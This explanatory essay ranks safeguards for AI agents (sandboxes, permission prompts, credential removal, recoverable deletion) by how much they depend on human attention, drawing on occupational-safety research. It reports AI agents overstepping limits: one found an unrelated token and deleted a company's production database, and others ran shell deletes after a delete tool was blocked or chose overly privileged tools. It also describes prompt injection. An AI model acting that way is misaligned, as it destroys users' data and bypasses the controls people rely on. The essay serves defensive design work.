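# Ranking safeguards for AI agents by how little they depend on human attention

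## What is the hierarchy of controls, and does it work?

The hierarchy of controls is a ranking that workplace-safety professionals use to decide which protective measure to try first. It runs from removing the hazard, at the top, to gear that protects only the people who wear it properly, at the bottom. Safety specialists developed it for work with machines, chemicals and sharp tools, where people cannot stay careful all day. The same problem arises with AI agents that can delete files or send messages on a person's behalf, because their safety often depends on that person spotting a bad action in time.

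An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account. The model itself produces only text, so it writes a request to run a tool, known as a tool call, and the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result. The model then writes its next request based on that result.

Suppose a self-employed decorator asks an agent to save last year's emailed invoices to a folder and delete old newsletters from her inbox. The agent may make several hundred tool calls to search, open messages, save attachments and delete emails. Most are harmless, but the agent may also delete a client's message because its logo and "unsubscribe" link make it look like a newsletter.

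A permission prompt pauses the agent until a person approves or refuses one action. When the agent is about to delete 140 messages, the decorator sees a list of them and clicks yes or no, so the prompt protects her only if she reads the list. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. If the invoice folder is the only part of her computer the agent can reach, a mistaken command cannot erase her photographs, whether or not she is watching. The sandbox does not protect the client's message, because the agent needs the mailbox to do its job.

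An agent can make mistakes, and an attacker can also redirect it through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads. An email from a stranger might contain a line telling any AI system that reads it to forward the decorator's bank statements to an outside address. Her request and the stranger's line both reach the model as text, and the model may act on the wrong one.

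### The five levels and the reason for their order

The idea of ranking safeguards is older than computing. According to *Rethinking the Hierarchy of Controls* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, early industrial safety practice often relied on workers to behave safely, but during the twentieth century specialists realised that they had to deal with hazards at their source. The best-known ranking today comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five levels in order of preference.

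Elimination removes the hazard, for instance by changing a work process so that nobody has to handle a toxic chemical or a sharp tool. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, as when a printer switches from solvent-based to plant-based inks. Engineering controls leave the hazard in place but keep it away from people through protective barriers, ventilation or modified equipment. Administrative controls change how people work through training, job rotation, rest breaks or slower production lines. Personal protective equipment, the last level, includes gloves, safety glasses, hard hats and respirators.

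NIOSH justifies the order mainly by how much each level depends on people. CDC says the top three levels are more effective because they control exposures "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two "require significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors". By the same reasoning, a good engineering control should need little action from the user, resist tampering, and not make the work harder. The last condition matters because people find ways around safeguards that slow them down. Occupational Health & Safety likewise criticizes administrative controls for depending on diligence, supervision and the absence of fatigue or distraction. Psychologists call this kind of watchfulness vigilance and study how it declines.

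Elimination and substitution, the top two levels, are often the hardest to fit into an existing process, though they may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. A substitute can also bring new risks, and CDC advises comparing these with the original ones before switching. Employers can use several levels at once, and they must still provide protective equipment while they are putting better controls in place or where those controls leave too much risk.

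In practice, the levels are harder to separate than NIOSH's pyramid suggests. An article in Occupational Health & Safety describes mail workers who cut their hands reaching into deep, sharp-edged boxes. The employer first required cut-resistant gloves, but they made sorting clumsy and workers wore them inconsistently. A simple pushing tool then let workers move items without reaching in. The article describes the tool as an engineering control, a substitution and the elimination of the hazard. Strictly, the tool did not eliminate the hazard, because the edges stayed sharp and a worker in a hurry could still reach in by hand. The article gives no injury figures from before or after the change, so the case illustrates the reasoning behind the hierarchy but doesn't show whether it works.

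Other professional bodies draw the levels differently. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, presents NIOSH's pyramid as one version of a flexible concept and describes the lowest-ranked options, such as warnings, procedures and protective equipment, as "worker-dependent". The versions all place controls that depend on the worker at the bottom, and researchers can check that placement against injury records.

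### What injury records show

The broadest check is *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review published by the Campbell Collaboration, a network that reviews evidence for policy. It covers 100 studies of 120 interventions. Sixteen of the studies were randomized trials, and 30 were controlled before-and-after studies, which compare the change at workplaces that adopted a measure with the change at workplaces that did not. The other 54 followed figures at several points over time, and 24 of those had no comparison group.

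Dyreborg and colleagues pooled results as odds ratios where the studies were similar enough. The odds of injury are the number of people injured divided by the number not injured. An odds ratio divides the odds among people who had the safety measure by the odds among people who did not, so 1 means no difference and 0.28 means the odds were 72% lower with the measure. The table gives their main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals.

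| Kind of measure | Follow-up and design | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 12 months, before-and-after studies | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Engineering controls | Up to 12 months, one randomized trial | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Teaching and education | Up to 12 months, three before-and-after studies | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Group discussion and counselling | Up to 12 months, two randomized trials | 0.67 (0.38–1.21) |
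| Skills training and individual coaching | Too varied to pool | Single studies: 0.37 to 1.11 |
| Enforcement of safety law | 12 to 36 months, before-and-after studies | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Combined measures for individuals and organizations | Up to 12 months, before-and-after studies | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) |

Engineering controls come out well ahead, and Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that the evidence agrees with the hierarchy. The 0.28 deserves some caution because it seems to combine only two evaluations, of a safer case cutter for young workers and a redesigned hospital container for used needles. With the new container, the odds ratio was 0.18 for injuries at the container itself but 0.85 for all sharps injuries, so a measure can greatly reduce the hazard it addresses and still leave most of the surrounding danger in place.

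The interval for teaching runs from a large benefit to a substantial harm, so the estimate doesn't establish whether teaching helps, harms or has no effect. Skills training succeeded in at least one study. Gregersen and colleagues gave Swedish telephone repair workers nearly eight hours of driving instruction, including practice in a skid simulator, and found an odds ratio for accidents of 0.60 over two years. Daltroy and colleagues taught safe lifting to some 4,000 US postal workers and found no benefit, with an odds ratio of 1.11. Dyreborg and colleagues stress that workers still need training, but find that training alone should not be expected to reduce injury rates.

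Comparisons between a change of equipment and a change of behaviour on much the same problem are more telling than the pooled averages. Banco and colleagues tested both the safer case cutter and a 15-minute training session in using cutters. The new cutter had an odds ratio of 0.51 and the training 0.91, although neither result was statistically significant. The contrast is sharper among loggers in West Virginia, where Bell found an odds ratio of 0.27 at companies that replaced some chainsaw work with tree-cutting machines. Bell and Grushecky found an odds ratio of 1.00 for a programme of eight hours' training for company representatives, with site visits and incentives.

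### Removing the decision to use a safeguard

The finding most relevant to human attention is that engineering controls differ in their effects. Dyreborg and colleagues report larger effects where a control worked without any "decision-to-use" by workers. Their main example is hospital needles. Smollen and Whitby's team each studied hospitals that introduced safer devices, trained staff and then removed the old devices. Needlestick injuries fell by 80% in Smollen's study and 51% in the study by Whitby's team. They fell by 22% in Reddy and Emery's study of an 800-bed Texas hospital that introduced safety syringes but let staff keep getting the old kind. Equipment for lifting patients also depends on staff choosing to use it. At one medical centre that provided lifts, injuries did not fall, and few staff had started using them.

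These comparisons are between different hospitals, which may have differed in other ways, and the pooled figures give less support than the review's summary suggests. Among the controlled studies, controls that needed no decision by workers had a combined odds ratio of 0.31, but Dyreborg and colleagues give no matching figure for controls that did need one. Among the studies that followed figures over time, the odds ratios are nearly equal, at 0.58 for controls that worked by themselves and 0.55 for those that required action. Dyreborg and colleagues read this pair as pointing towards an advantage for automatic controls, but it does not. They also class the ceiling lifts in one study as working independently of staff, but elsewhere cite the same study as an example of equipment that staff must choose to use.

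Part of the confusion is that a worker can face two separate decisions: whether to pick up the safe device or the old one, and whether to trigger the safe device's safety mechanism. A "passive" safety needle covers itself automatically, while an "active" one needs an extra step from the nurse. *Use of safety-engineered devices by healthcare workers for intravenous and/or phlebotomy procedures* left out active devices on the grounds that passive ones were clearly better. Direct comparisons are scarce, however. *Safety engineered injection devices for intramuscular, subcutaneous and intradermal injections*, a review of nine studies, contains none. In a survey of Polish nurses, *Non-Safety and Safety Device Sharp Injuries*, both kinds were safer than conventional needles, and the difference between them was not significant.

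Removing the old device therefore has better support than automating the new one. Rogues and colleagues studied a needle whose sheath the worker had to trigger by hand, in a hospital that had removed the older needles, and the odds ratio was still 0.62. With the older needles gone, workers did not have to remember to choose the safer one, though they could still forget to close the sheath.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

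Dyreborg and colleagues rated 38 of the 120 interventions as high-quality evidence and 50 as low. Participants in nearly all of them knew they were part of a safety programme, which can change how people behave and report injuries. Some workplaces adopted a measure after an unusually bad period, so injuries would probably have fallen anyway. The reviewers had too few studies of each kind to check whether disappointing results had gone unpublished. Their search ended in July 2015, and 85 of the 100 studies came from North America or Europe. For engineering controls followed for more than three years, the studies without a control group gave only limited evidence of a small effect.

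The reviewers counted elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so their results cannot show whether the hierarchy's top three levels are in the right order. They also classed surgeons' double gloves and a new protective uniform for New York firefighters as engineering controls, although NIOSH treats gloves and similar gear as protective equipment, the lowest level. Both measures had strong results, with odds ratios of 0.33 and 0.36. The reviewers found two evaluations of administrative controls as such and judged the evidence insufficient. The review supports a rougher division than five ranks, in which changing the equipment and surroundings that everyone works with tends to prevent more injuries than instructing individuals.

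For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), the research organization RAND Europe examined 53 reviews published since 2015. Many individual interventions showed benefits, but the evidence was too patchy for general conclusions about what works. Of 90 evaluations of safety training, only three measured accident or injury rates. The others used indirect measures, such as knowledge or attitudes, and the least certain link is between better attitudes and fewer injuries.

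### The objection that fit matters more than rank

Health care has adopted the hierarchy widely, and the most developed criticism of it comes from there. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) studied teams in four hospitals of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The teams had learned to look for hazards before anyone came to harm, and planned 42 measures against those they found. Two of the researchers independently sorted the measures into NIOSH's levels, agreed on 86% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. They counted 35 administrative controls, six engineering controls and one substitution, which was a new standard pump to replace the mixture of devices a hospital had been using to prevent blood clots.

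This is a poor result by the hierarchy's standards, and it may mean that hospitals are bad at designing safeguards. Liberati and colleagues argue that the ranking itself may be at fault. They did not assess whether any of the 42 measures reduced harm, so they rely on argument and on other people's research.

They first object that the hierarchy sorts measures by their visible form. "Training" can mean a lecture or a realistic simulation for a whole clinical team, and the two may not work equally well. Their own engineering controls, for example, include prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. The software enforces the pause, but the pharmacist still has to notice the wrong dose. A permission prompt for an AI agent likewise enforces a pause but relies on a person to notice the problem. The Campbell results partly support this objection.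 Two programmes of group discussion, one with Swedish drivers and one with farming families, had odds ratios of about 0.5 over one to three years. That is far better than the pooled figure for one-way teaching, a difference that would not show in a table with a single row for "education".

Liberati and colleagues' central objection is that the hierarchy ignores whether a measure suits the particular hazard, which they call "congruence". If patients are harmed because staff do not know a procedure, teaching it may do more than new equipment. A measure that relies heavily on human behaviour can then work very well, provided its designers can explain how it is supposed to prevent the harm. They would prefer to classify safety strategies without ranking them and to choose among them based on local conditions.

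Dyreborg and colleagues also found that interventions worked better when they were based on firm knowledge of what caused the injuries. Engineering controls usually target one specific hazard, while training programmes often aim at workplace injuries in general. Some of engineering's lead may therefore come from better fit to the hazard, and the review cannot separate this from the effect of the type of control. But fit does not explain the whole lead. Two of the three teaching studies in the pooled estimate dealt specifically with needlestick injuries, and neither found a significant benefit, though both had serious weaknesses. The box-cutter training was also about as specific as training can be, and it achieved little.

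The remaining objection is that the hierarchy describes what a measure consists of but not what gets an organization to adopt it and keep using it, such as support from managers and influential clinicians. The hospital lifts that staff seldom used show that engineering controls also depend on this support. Withdrawing the old needles partly answers the objection, because managers need to be persuaded only once, when they buy the equipment, and the result then no longer depends on each nurse's enthusiasm.

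Health care still uses the hierarchy despite the criticism. *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, published in 2026, describes a national course, completed by 483 people, that encouraged NHS patient-safety specialists to judge safety measures by the hierarchy. Researchers still grade hospitals' recommendations by a simplified three-level version, as in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*. Hospital records could in principle show whether higher-ranked recommendations prevent more repeat incidents, but *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of local incident investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on recurrence. In one study it covered, local managers rated 84% of 277 implemented actions as having made things "better" or "much better", but those ratings are opinions, not incident counts.

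The clearest example of a low-ranked measure working comes from the Campbell review. Bull followed metalworkers in Norway whose employer made eye protection compulsory and dismissed anyone who still went without it after two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the improvement was still present ten years later. The study covered one workplace and had no comparison group, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Safety glasses suited the hazard, and the rule left workers little choice about wearing them. The rule also required supervisors to keep checking, year after year, for workers who had taken their glasses off.

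## How do safeguards for AI agents fit the hierarchy?

Workplace controls protect people from machines, but an AI agent usually puts files, accounts and data at risk, and a person is often the safeguard. Programmers already faced a similar problem, because one careless command can destroy a company's database, and some borrowed the hierarchy of controls to deal with it. Safety engineers have also applied ideas from their field to AI.

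### Earlier adaptations

*The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, by the software trainer Hillel Wayne, applies the five levels to an accident Wayne had as a junior developer. Wayne had two command windows open side by side, one for the company's live system, called production, and one for a development copy. Wayne typed a command into the wrong window and had to restore the production database from a backup.

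Elimination would mean doing without the database, which is impractical, but Wayne finds the idea useful for asking whether a dangerous thing is necessary. For substitution, Wayne suggests giving developers a read-only copy of the data, or a database that stores each deletion as a new entry, so that a later entry can undo it. Engineering controls include permission settings that forbid deletion and automatic logouts for idle connections. A policy that junior staff stay out of production is an administrative control. Personal protective equipment fits poorly, because any program that stands between a person and a hazard is arguably an engineering control. Wayne's best example of protective equipment is a red background for production windows.

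Wayne distinguishes engineering controls, which take effort to break, from administrative controls, which take effort to follow. A rushed or forgetful person therefore leaves an engineering control in place but skips an administrative one. Confirmation boxes are harder to classify. Wayne calls a box that asks for the letter "y" a famously weak engineering control, because people who often see it learn to press the key without reading. A box that asks for the name of the database is stronger, since a person used to typing "local" will type the wrong word in production and the command will fail. Wayne thinks this second box could reasonably be called either an engineering or an administrative control.

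A safeguard is easy to move up the hierarchy in software, whereas the same step in a factory might require a new machine. One of Wayne's employers wanted to release new versions only at quiet times of day, so the team added a line that stopped the release program from running at busy times. Nobody had to remember the rule anymore, although the program could still be overridden. Schwab, who also applies the hierarchy to software, classes as administrative controls anything that engineers must read, enforce in code review or learn in training. Schwab places automated monitoring between administrative controls and protective equipment, because somebody still has to respond to the alarm.

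Safety engineers start instead with the AI system. The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) asks whether the popular idea of "guardrails" is too simple, and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control AI risks.

*Human control of AI and autonomy* (University of York, 2019), by John McDermid, who directed a programme there on the safety of autonomous systems, explains why human control varies. A person can override a system only with enough time, knowledge and skill, and the knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system. A judge who receives a sentencing recommendation can consult case law, but someone whose only information comes from the system may just click "OK". Skills also fade when they are seldom used, and people may be reluctant to override technology they have come to trust.

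Where people cannot intervene in time, McDermid moves human control earlier, to the decision to put the system into operation. Stock exchanges do this with an automatic off switch that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a range people chose in advance, so nobody has to be watching at the time. Intervening during operation and setting limits beforehand both count as human control, but they demand very different kinds of attention.

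### A test based on attention

Two American patient-safety schemes sort measures by how much they depend on people staying alert. The National Center for Patient Safety (NCPS) describes its stronger actions as "not reliant on individual memory/vigilance" and its weaker ones as reliant on them. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) labels each strategy "System", "System and Human" or "Human" in ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness*. For example, a feeding syringe that physically cannot connect to an intravenous line belongs under "System", and a reminder to read the label belongs under "Human".

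The two schemes disagree about the cases in between. NCPS puts warnings and double checks in its weakest group, while ISMP puts warnings in the middle. ISMP also lists an independent double check twice, in the middle group as a "redundancy" and in the lowest group as a rule for children's medicines. One reason may be that "relies on vigilance" can cover very different amounts of vigilance. A pharmacist who checks one rare drug a week and a nurse who answers an alert every few minutes both have to pay attention, but the nurse has far more chances to miss something.

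In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, the injury researchers Baker and Haddon (1974) preferred "passive" protection to "active", partly because of how often active protection requires people to do something. The same distinction separates the two kinds of safety needle. Purifying a town's water is passive, whereas telling residents to boil their own is active. An airbag requires nothing from the driver, but a seat belt has to be fastened on every trip. Reminder buzzers and lights in 1972 cars had no substantial effect on belt use, and most people found ways around them. In 1974 cars that would not start until the front-seat occupants had dealt with their belts, still only about half of drivers wore them, compared with a quarter in other cars.

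*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) cites an argument by Huang and colleagues that stepping in before an agent acts is often safer than filtering afterwards, because some harms can't be undone once the action runs.

Combining the schemes above gives one question to ask of any safeguard: what must a person notice, how often, and by when, for it to work? The answers show how hard the problem is to see, how many chances there are to miss it, and when noticing it no longer helps. This question is not a published standard, and nobody has validated it as a scale.

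Where a safeguard ranks depends on whether we count the attention it needs at run time or at set-up. Run-time attention is what a person must notice while the agent works for the safeguard to succeed. Set-up attention is the care a person must take when configuring or maintaining it. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a UT Austin lecture, similarly says that every permission system determines what an agent can touch and when it must ask. Limiting what the agent can touch mostly takes set-up attention, while requiring it to ask creates work at run time.

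Attention during set-up is usually easier to supply. An expert can take time to configure a limit, test it and ask a colleague to check it. One good configuration can then protect thousands of users. But a mistake stays in force through every later task, and nothing draws attention to it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares three ways of isolating its Claude models. According to the "User Reliance" row of the comparison, users of Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on their own computers, must interpret commands. The row lists "N/A" for Claude's online code tool and for Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. That is a fair description of run time, but a Cowork user still chooses which folder to share and which outside services to connect, and those choices determine how much damage the agent can do.

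The closest published scheme for agents comes from Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent systems in production and 26 security plugins, and qualitatively rated five kinds of safeguard by the mental burden on users and the strength of the security guarantee. Permission prompts, which 15 of the 21 systems use, rate high on burden, and high on security because no sensitive action can proceed without consent. But Wang and colleagues also say that users who face repeated prompts turn into "OK-button machines". The software ensures that a sensitive action waits for a click, and the protection depends on whether the person clicking has read the request. A ranking by dependence on human attention therefore counts the burden on users as a weakness in the guarantee.

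*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) instead ranks technical controls for agents by how critical they are, beginning with "cardinal" controls that organizations must adopt. This ranking helps an organization decide what to install first, but it does not show which controls will stop working when the staff are tired.

### One agent and a customer table

In a hypothetical example, an agent maintains the database of an online bicycle parts shop, and the owner asks it to clear out old test data. The database contains the live customer table and a test copy with a similar name. The agent confuses the names and requests deletion of the live table. The table below gives one safeguard for this case at each level of the hierarchy.

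| Level and safeguard | What must a person notice? | How often? | By when? | Set-up attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination: the agent has no credential (password or key) for the production database | Nothing | Never | No deadline | Check that no production credential sits in a file or tool the agent can reach |
| Substitution: the database keeps deleted data for 30 days | That customer records are missing | After each wrong deletion | Within 30 days | Set the period and block permanent deletion |
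| Engineering control: a rule in code rejects commands that delete customer data | Nothing | Never | No deadline | Cover every command that can remove the data, and test the rule |
| Administrative control: a permission prompt | That the request names the live table | At every prompt | Before clicking "approve" | Choose which actions trigger a prompt |
| Personal protective equipment, by analogy: a person reads the log next day | A wrong deletion among the day's entries | Every day | While recovery is still possible | Record every action where the agent cannot edit the record |

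If the agent has no production credential, its request fails, whatever caused the agent to make it. Anthropic makes the same point about isolation, noting that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an unexpected choice by the model or an outside attacker. Baker and Haddon valued roadside guardrails for a similar reason, because guardrails protect people in a crash whether the driver was drunk or a tyre burst. The drawback for the shop is that someone other than the agent now has to make any changes to the live data.

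The rule in code also needs no run-time attention, but its author has to foresee the ways data can disappear. In SQL, the usual language for databases, the command DROP removes a table. A rule that blocks only DROP would still allow DELETE, which can remove every customer record and leave the table empty. Similarly, the UT Austin lecture lists among common misunderstandings the belief that a rule against one form of the delete command means an agent can never delete files. The shop would do better to have the database refuse every deletion attempted by the agent's account.

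Recoverable deletion depends on human attention more than its high level suggests, because somebody has to notice the loss in time, and small losses are easier to miss. If the whole customer table disappears, the owner will probably hear about it within hours from people who cannot log in. But if the agent deletes the records of 40 customers who order once a year, the 30-day recovery period may end before anyone looks for them.

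The permission prompt can prevent either error only if the owner knows which table is live and sees its name in the message. If the message shows only a long command, reading it carefully may not help. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not relying on prompts in Cowork, whose typical users cannot judge such commands. Requiring the owner to type the table's name would make the mistake easier to catch, but an owner who approves work on the live table every day would soon type that name from habit too.

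Reading the log once a day is less tiring than answering a prompt at every action, but it happens after the deletion. The entry may also look normal, because the account had permission to delete. Anthropic describes the same difficulty with data theft, where a manipulated agent's log can show only a successful, authorized request. Daily reading is much more useful when deletions are recoverable, because the reader has until the end of the 30 days to reverse them.

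The log therefore does better than the prompt on frequency and worse on timing. The test shows how each safeguard can fail, but it does not combine the three answers into a single score.

### Hard cases

An AI reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. It needs no attention from the owner while it runs, so it would rank equally with the rule in code if run-time attention were the only criterion. But it can be wrong. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates "neural" guardrails, in which a model judges each action, from "symbolic" ones, in which code applies fixed rules, and argues that only symbolic guardrails can guarantee that a particular requirement is met. Anthropic likewise says that defences built on models affect what an agent tends to do, while limits on its environment determine what it can do.

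The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a safeguard lets through. Anthropic says its reviewer catches roughly 83% of overeager actions, which would leave about one in six. An AI reviewer's place in the hierarchy therefore depends on its measured miss rate and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks, as well as on how much human attention it needs. If it refers doubtful actions to the owner, the owner has to give some attention during the run after all, and sees only the cases that the model found hard.

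Written instructions spare the owner from watching the agent only if the agent obeys them. For example, the owner might add "never delete live tables" to the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of every session. Anthropic's documentation calls these files "context, not enforced configuration" and says that strict compliance is not guaranteed. The agent may follow files longer than about 200 lines less reliably, and it may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules. An instruction given only in conversation can also disappear when the software condenses a long session.

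In the hierarchy, a written instruction is an administrative control, with the agent in the worker's place. Wang and colleagues compare it to asking the agent "to promise to behave", because an attacker may have redirected the model that reads the rule. An owner who wants certainty has to check what the agent did, which requires run-time attention. The owner can also turn the instruction into code, much as Wayne's team did with release times. In Claude Code, settings can block particular tools, and small programs called hooks run at fixed points regardless of the model's output.

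An automatic backup runs every night without anyone's help, but it doesn't prevent accidents. Wayne leaves backups out of the hierarchy because it covers preventing injury, not recovering from it. Baker and Haddon's approach can include them. They divided an injury into the periods before, during and after the event, and counted ambulances and hospital care among the ways to reduce harm.

The test has to treat making the shop's backup and using it separately, because making it needs no human attention at run time, but using it requires somebody to notice the loss before newer backups replace the last good one. Even then, any orders placed since that backup may be lost. The backup should rank high as a safeguard against accidental deletion, but it has no place in a ranking for leaks because it can't help if the agent has sent the customer list to a stranger.

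A sandbox needs little or no attention at run time once its boundary is right, but someone has to choose that boundary, and the right choice can change with the task. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 production systems let users configure such limits, and that the limits tend to widen. A user who clicks "always allow" to get past one interruption also loosens the limits for later actions. Only two of the systems offered any way to narrow them again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an overly broad configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task.

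How much attention a sandbox requires from users also depends heavily on whether it is on by default. One version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in a container cut off from the network, so OpenAI has already done much of the set-up for the user. Users of the coding agent Aider, which provides no sandbox, have to know that the protection is missing before they can add it. The UT Austin lecture warns against assuming that an agent's sandbox is on by default.

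### Where attention and the NIOSH order part

The NIOSH order also reflects how much controls depend on people, so the two rankings agree on most cases. They differ when a safeguard's form doesn't reliably indicate how much human attention it needs.

The classifications differ most on software that makes a person stop and check. Wayne classes the simple confirmation box as an engineering control, and Liberati and colleagues did the same with the prescribing software that waits for a pharmacist. Under the attention test, both are administrative controls, like the permission prompt.

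Recoverable deletion also ranks lower by run-time attention than in NIOSH's order. It is a substitution, which NIOSH places above engineering controls such as the shop's rule in code. But the rule needs no one to notice anything, while recoverable deletion needs someone to notice that customer data is missing. Recoverable deletion can, however, rescue data from a command that the rule's author forgot to cover. Wayne's read-only copy is another substitution but needs no run-time attention, so the test can separate two safeguards at the same level.

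Elimination and a well-written rule need equal human attention at run time, but they differ in how much they need during set-up. The owner has to find every credential to remove the agent's access, whereas writing the rule requires anticipating every harmful command and may require revisions whenever the database gains a new one. Elimination therefore usually still ranks first, but a forgotten password in an old settings file can cancel its advantage.

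NIOSH ranks protective equipment last, below administrative controls, partly because people have to keep wearing it. Protection that works automatically avoids that weakness. An airbag does not reduce the risk of a crash and protects only the people inside the car, but it requires less effort from them than any driving lesson. Automatic backups arguably belong higher in the ranking for the same reason, at least for losses that someone will notice.

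The test does not measure whether a safeguard fits the danger, a question Liberati and colleagues raised about the hierarchy itself. The shop's rule against deletion would work all night without supervision, but it would not stop the agent from emailing every customer the wrong price.

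## What is gained by taking a capability away?

Elimination means withholding a tool, credential or permission from an AI agent, so that nothing the model writes can use it. For example, the bicycle shop's agent has no password for the live database. OpenAI likewise tells companies in its guidance that access controls must stay effective "when agents are mistaken or misaligned". The drawback is that the agent can no longer do any useful work that needed the capability.

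The general principle, which security engineers call least privilege, is that a program should have only the access its job requires. Engineers seldom achieve this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, scripts that build and test software automatically, had more access than they needed. Excess access tends to persist because the people who have it mostly never use it, but an agent might.

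If an owner leaves extra tools in place, the agent may not pick the one with the narrowest access. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this in 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could all do the job, three with narrow access and three with broad access. Six of the 11 models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all the narrow ones. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but even the better models used broad tools more often when the researchers made the narrow ones return temporary errors, such as a dropped connection. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool, and in another 35 after trying two.

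### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented accident of this kind began with a failed credential. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

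The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, so this was overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorized. The agent looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. As far as Crane could tell, the backups were gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

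Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. He had given the agent explicit safety rules. When he asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, less reliable than the token and the request, because a model can produce a plausible account even when it is false.

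The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane announced on the Sunday that the data had been recovered, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

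Cooper blamed a token with full permissions and an old route into Railway's system that lacked its "delayed delete". Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that a person who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request sent directly by a program deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to both routes. It also keeps disaster backups at another site, and says the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable.

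The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that some tokens were limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. Both can be right, because those limits restrict where a token works, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token limited to PocketOS's production project could presumably still have deleted that project's volumes.

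Taking away any of several capabilities would have stopped the deletion or made it harmless. The request would have failed if the token had not been in a file the agent could read, or if the token could only change domains. With delayed deletion, the request would have succeeded, but Crane could have reversed it, since he was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Backups at another site would have limited the loss even if he had noticed the deletion a week later.

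To remove the token or replace it with a weaker one, Crane had to know what it could do, and nothing had warned him. Delayed deletion and offsite backups, by contrast, were up to Railway to provide, and they protect even customers who have never thought about tokens. But PocketOS is a single case, and both accounts come from interested parties, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting a product called Guardrails.

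### Making actions reversible

Delayed deletion is a substitution, because the agent keeps the capability in a less dangerous form. With read-only access, an agent can report which rental cars are free but cannot change a booking. If an agent can write drafts but not send them, a person has to send them. A staging copy lets an agent try a change on data that nobody depends on, provided the agent's credentials do not also open the live system, as they did at PocketOS.

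*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest evidence on damage to files. ("YOLO mode" is users' name for letting an agent run without asking permission.) The researchers collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. In total, 158 reports described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

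A report could have more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168 reports, most often because it did something the user had not intended. One agent was supposed to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unescaped "~" stands for that directory in a command. Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 reports, so a defence aimed at attackers would have missed most of this damage. Users were a cause in 105, mainly because they approved actions automatically or without enough information to judge them.

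The software that carries out the agent's tool calls contributed to 218 reports, more than the model did. In 77 of them, it restricted one tool but left the agent another with the same effect. For example, agents that could not use the built-in delete tool ran the delete command on the command line instead. Similarly, if a rule blocked only DROP, an agent could still delete the bicycle shop's data with another command.

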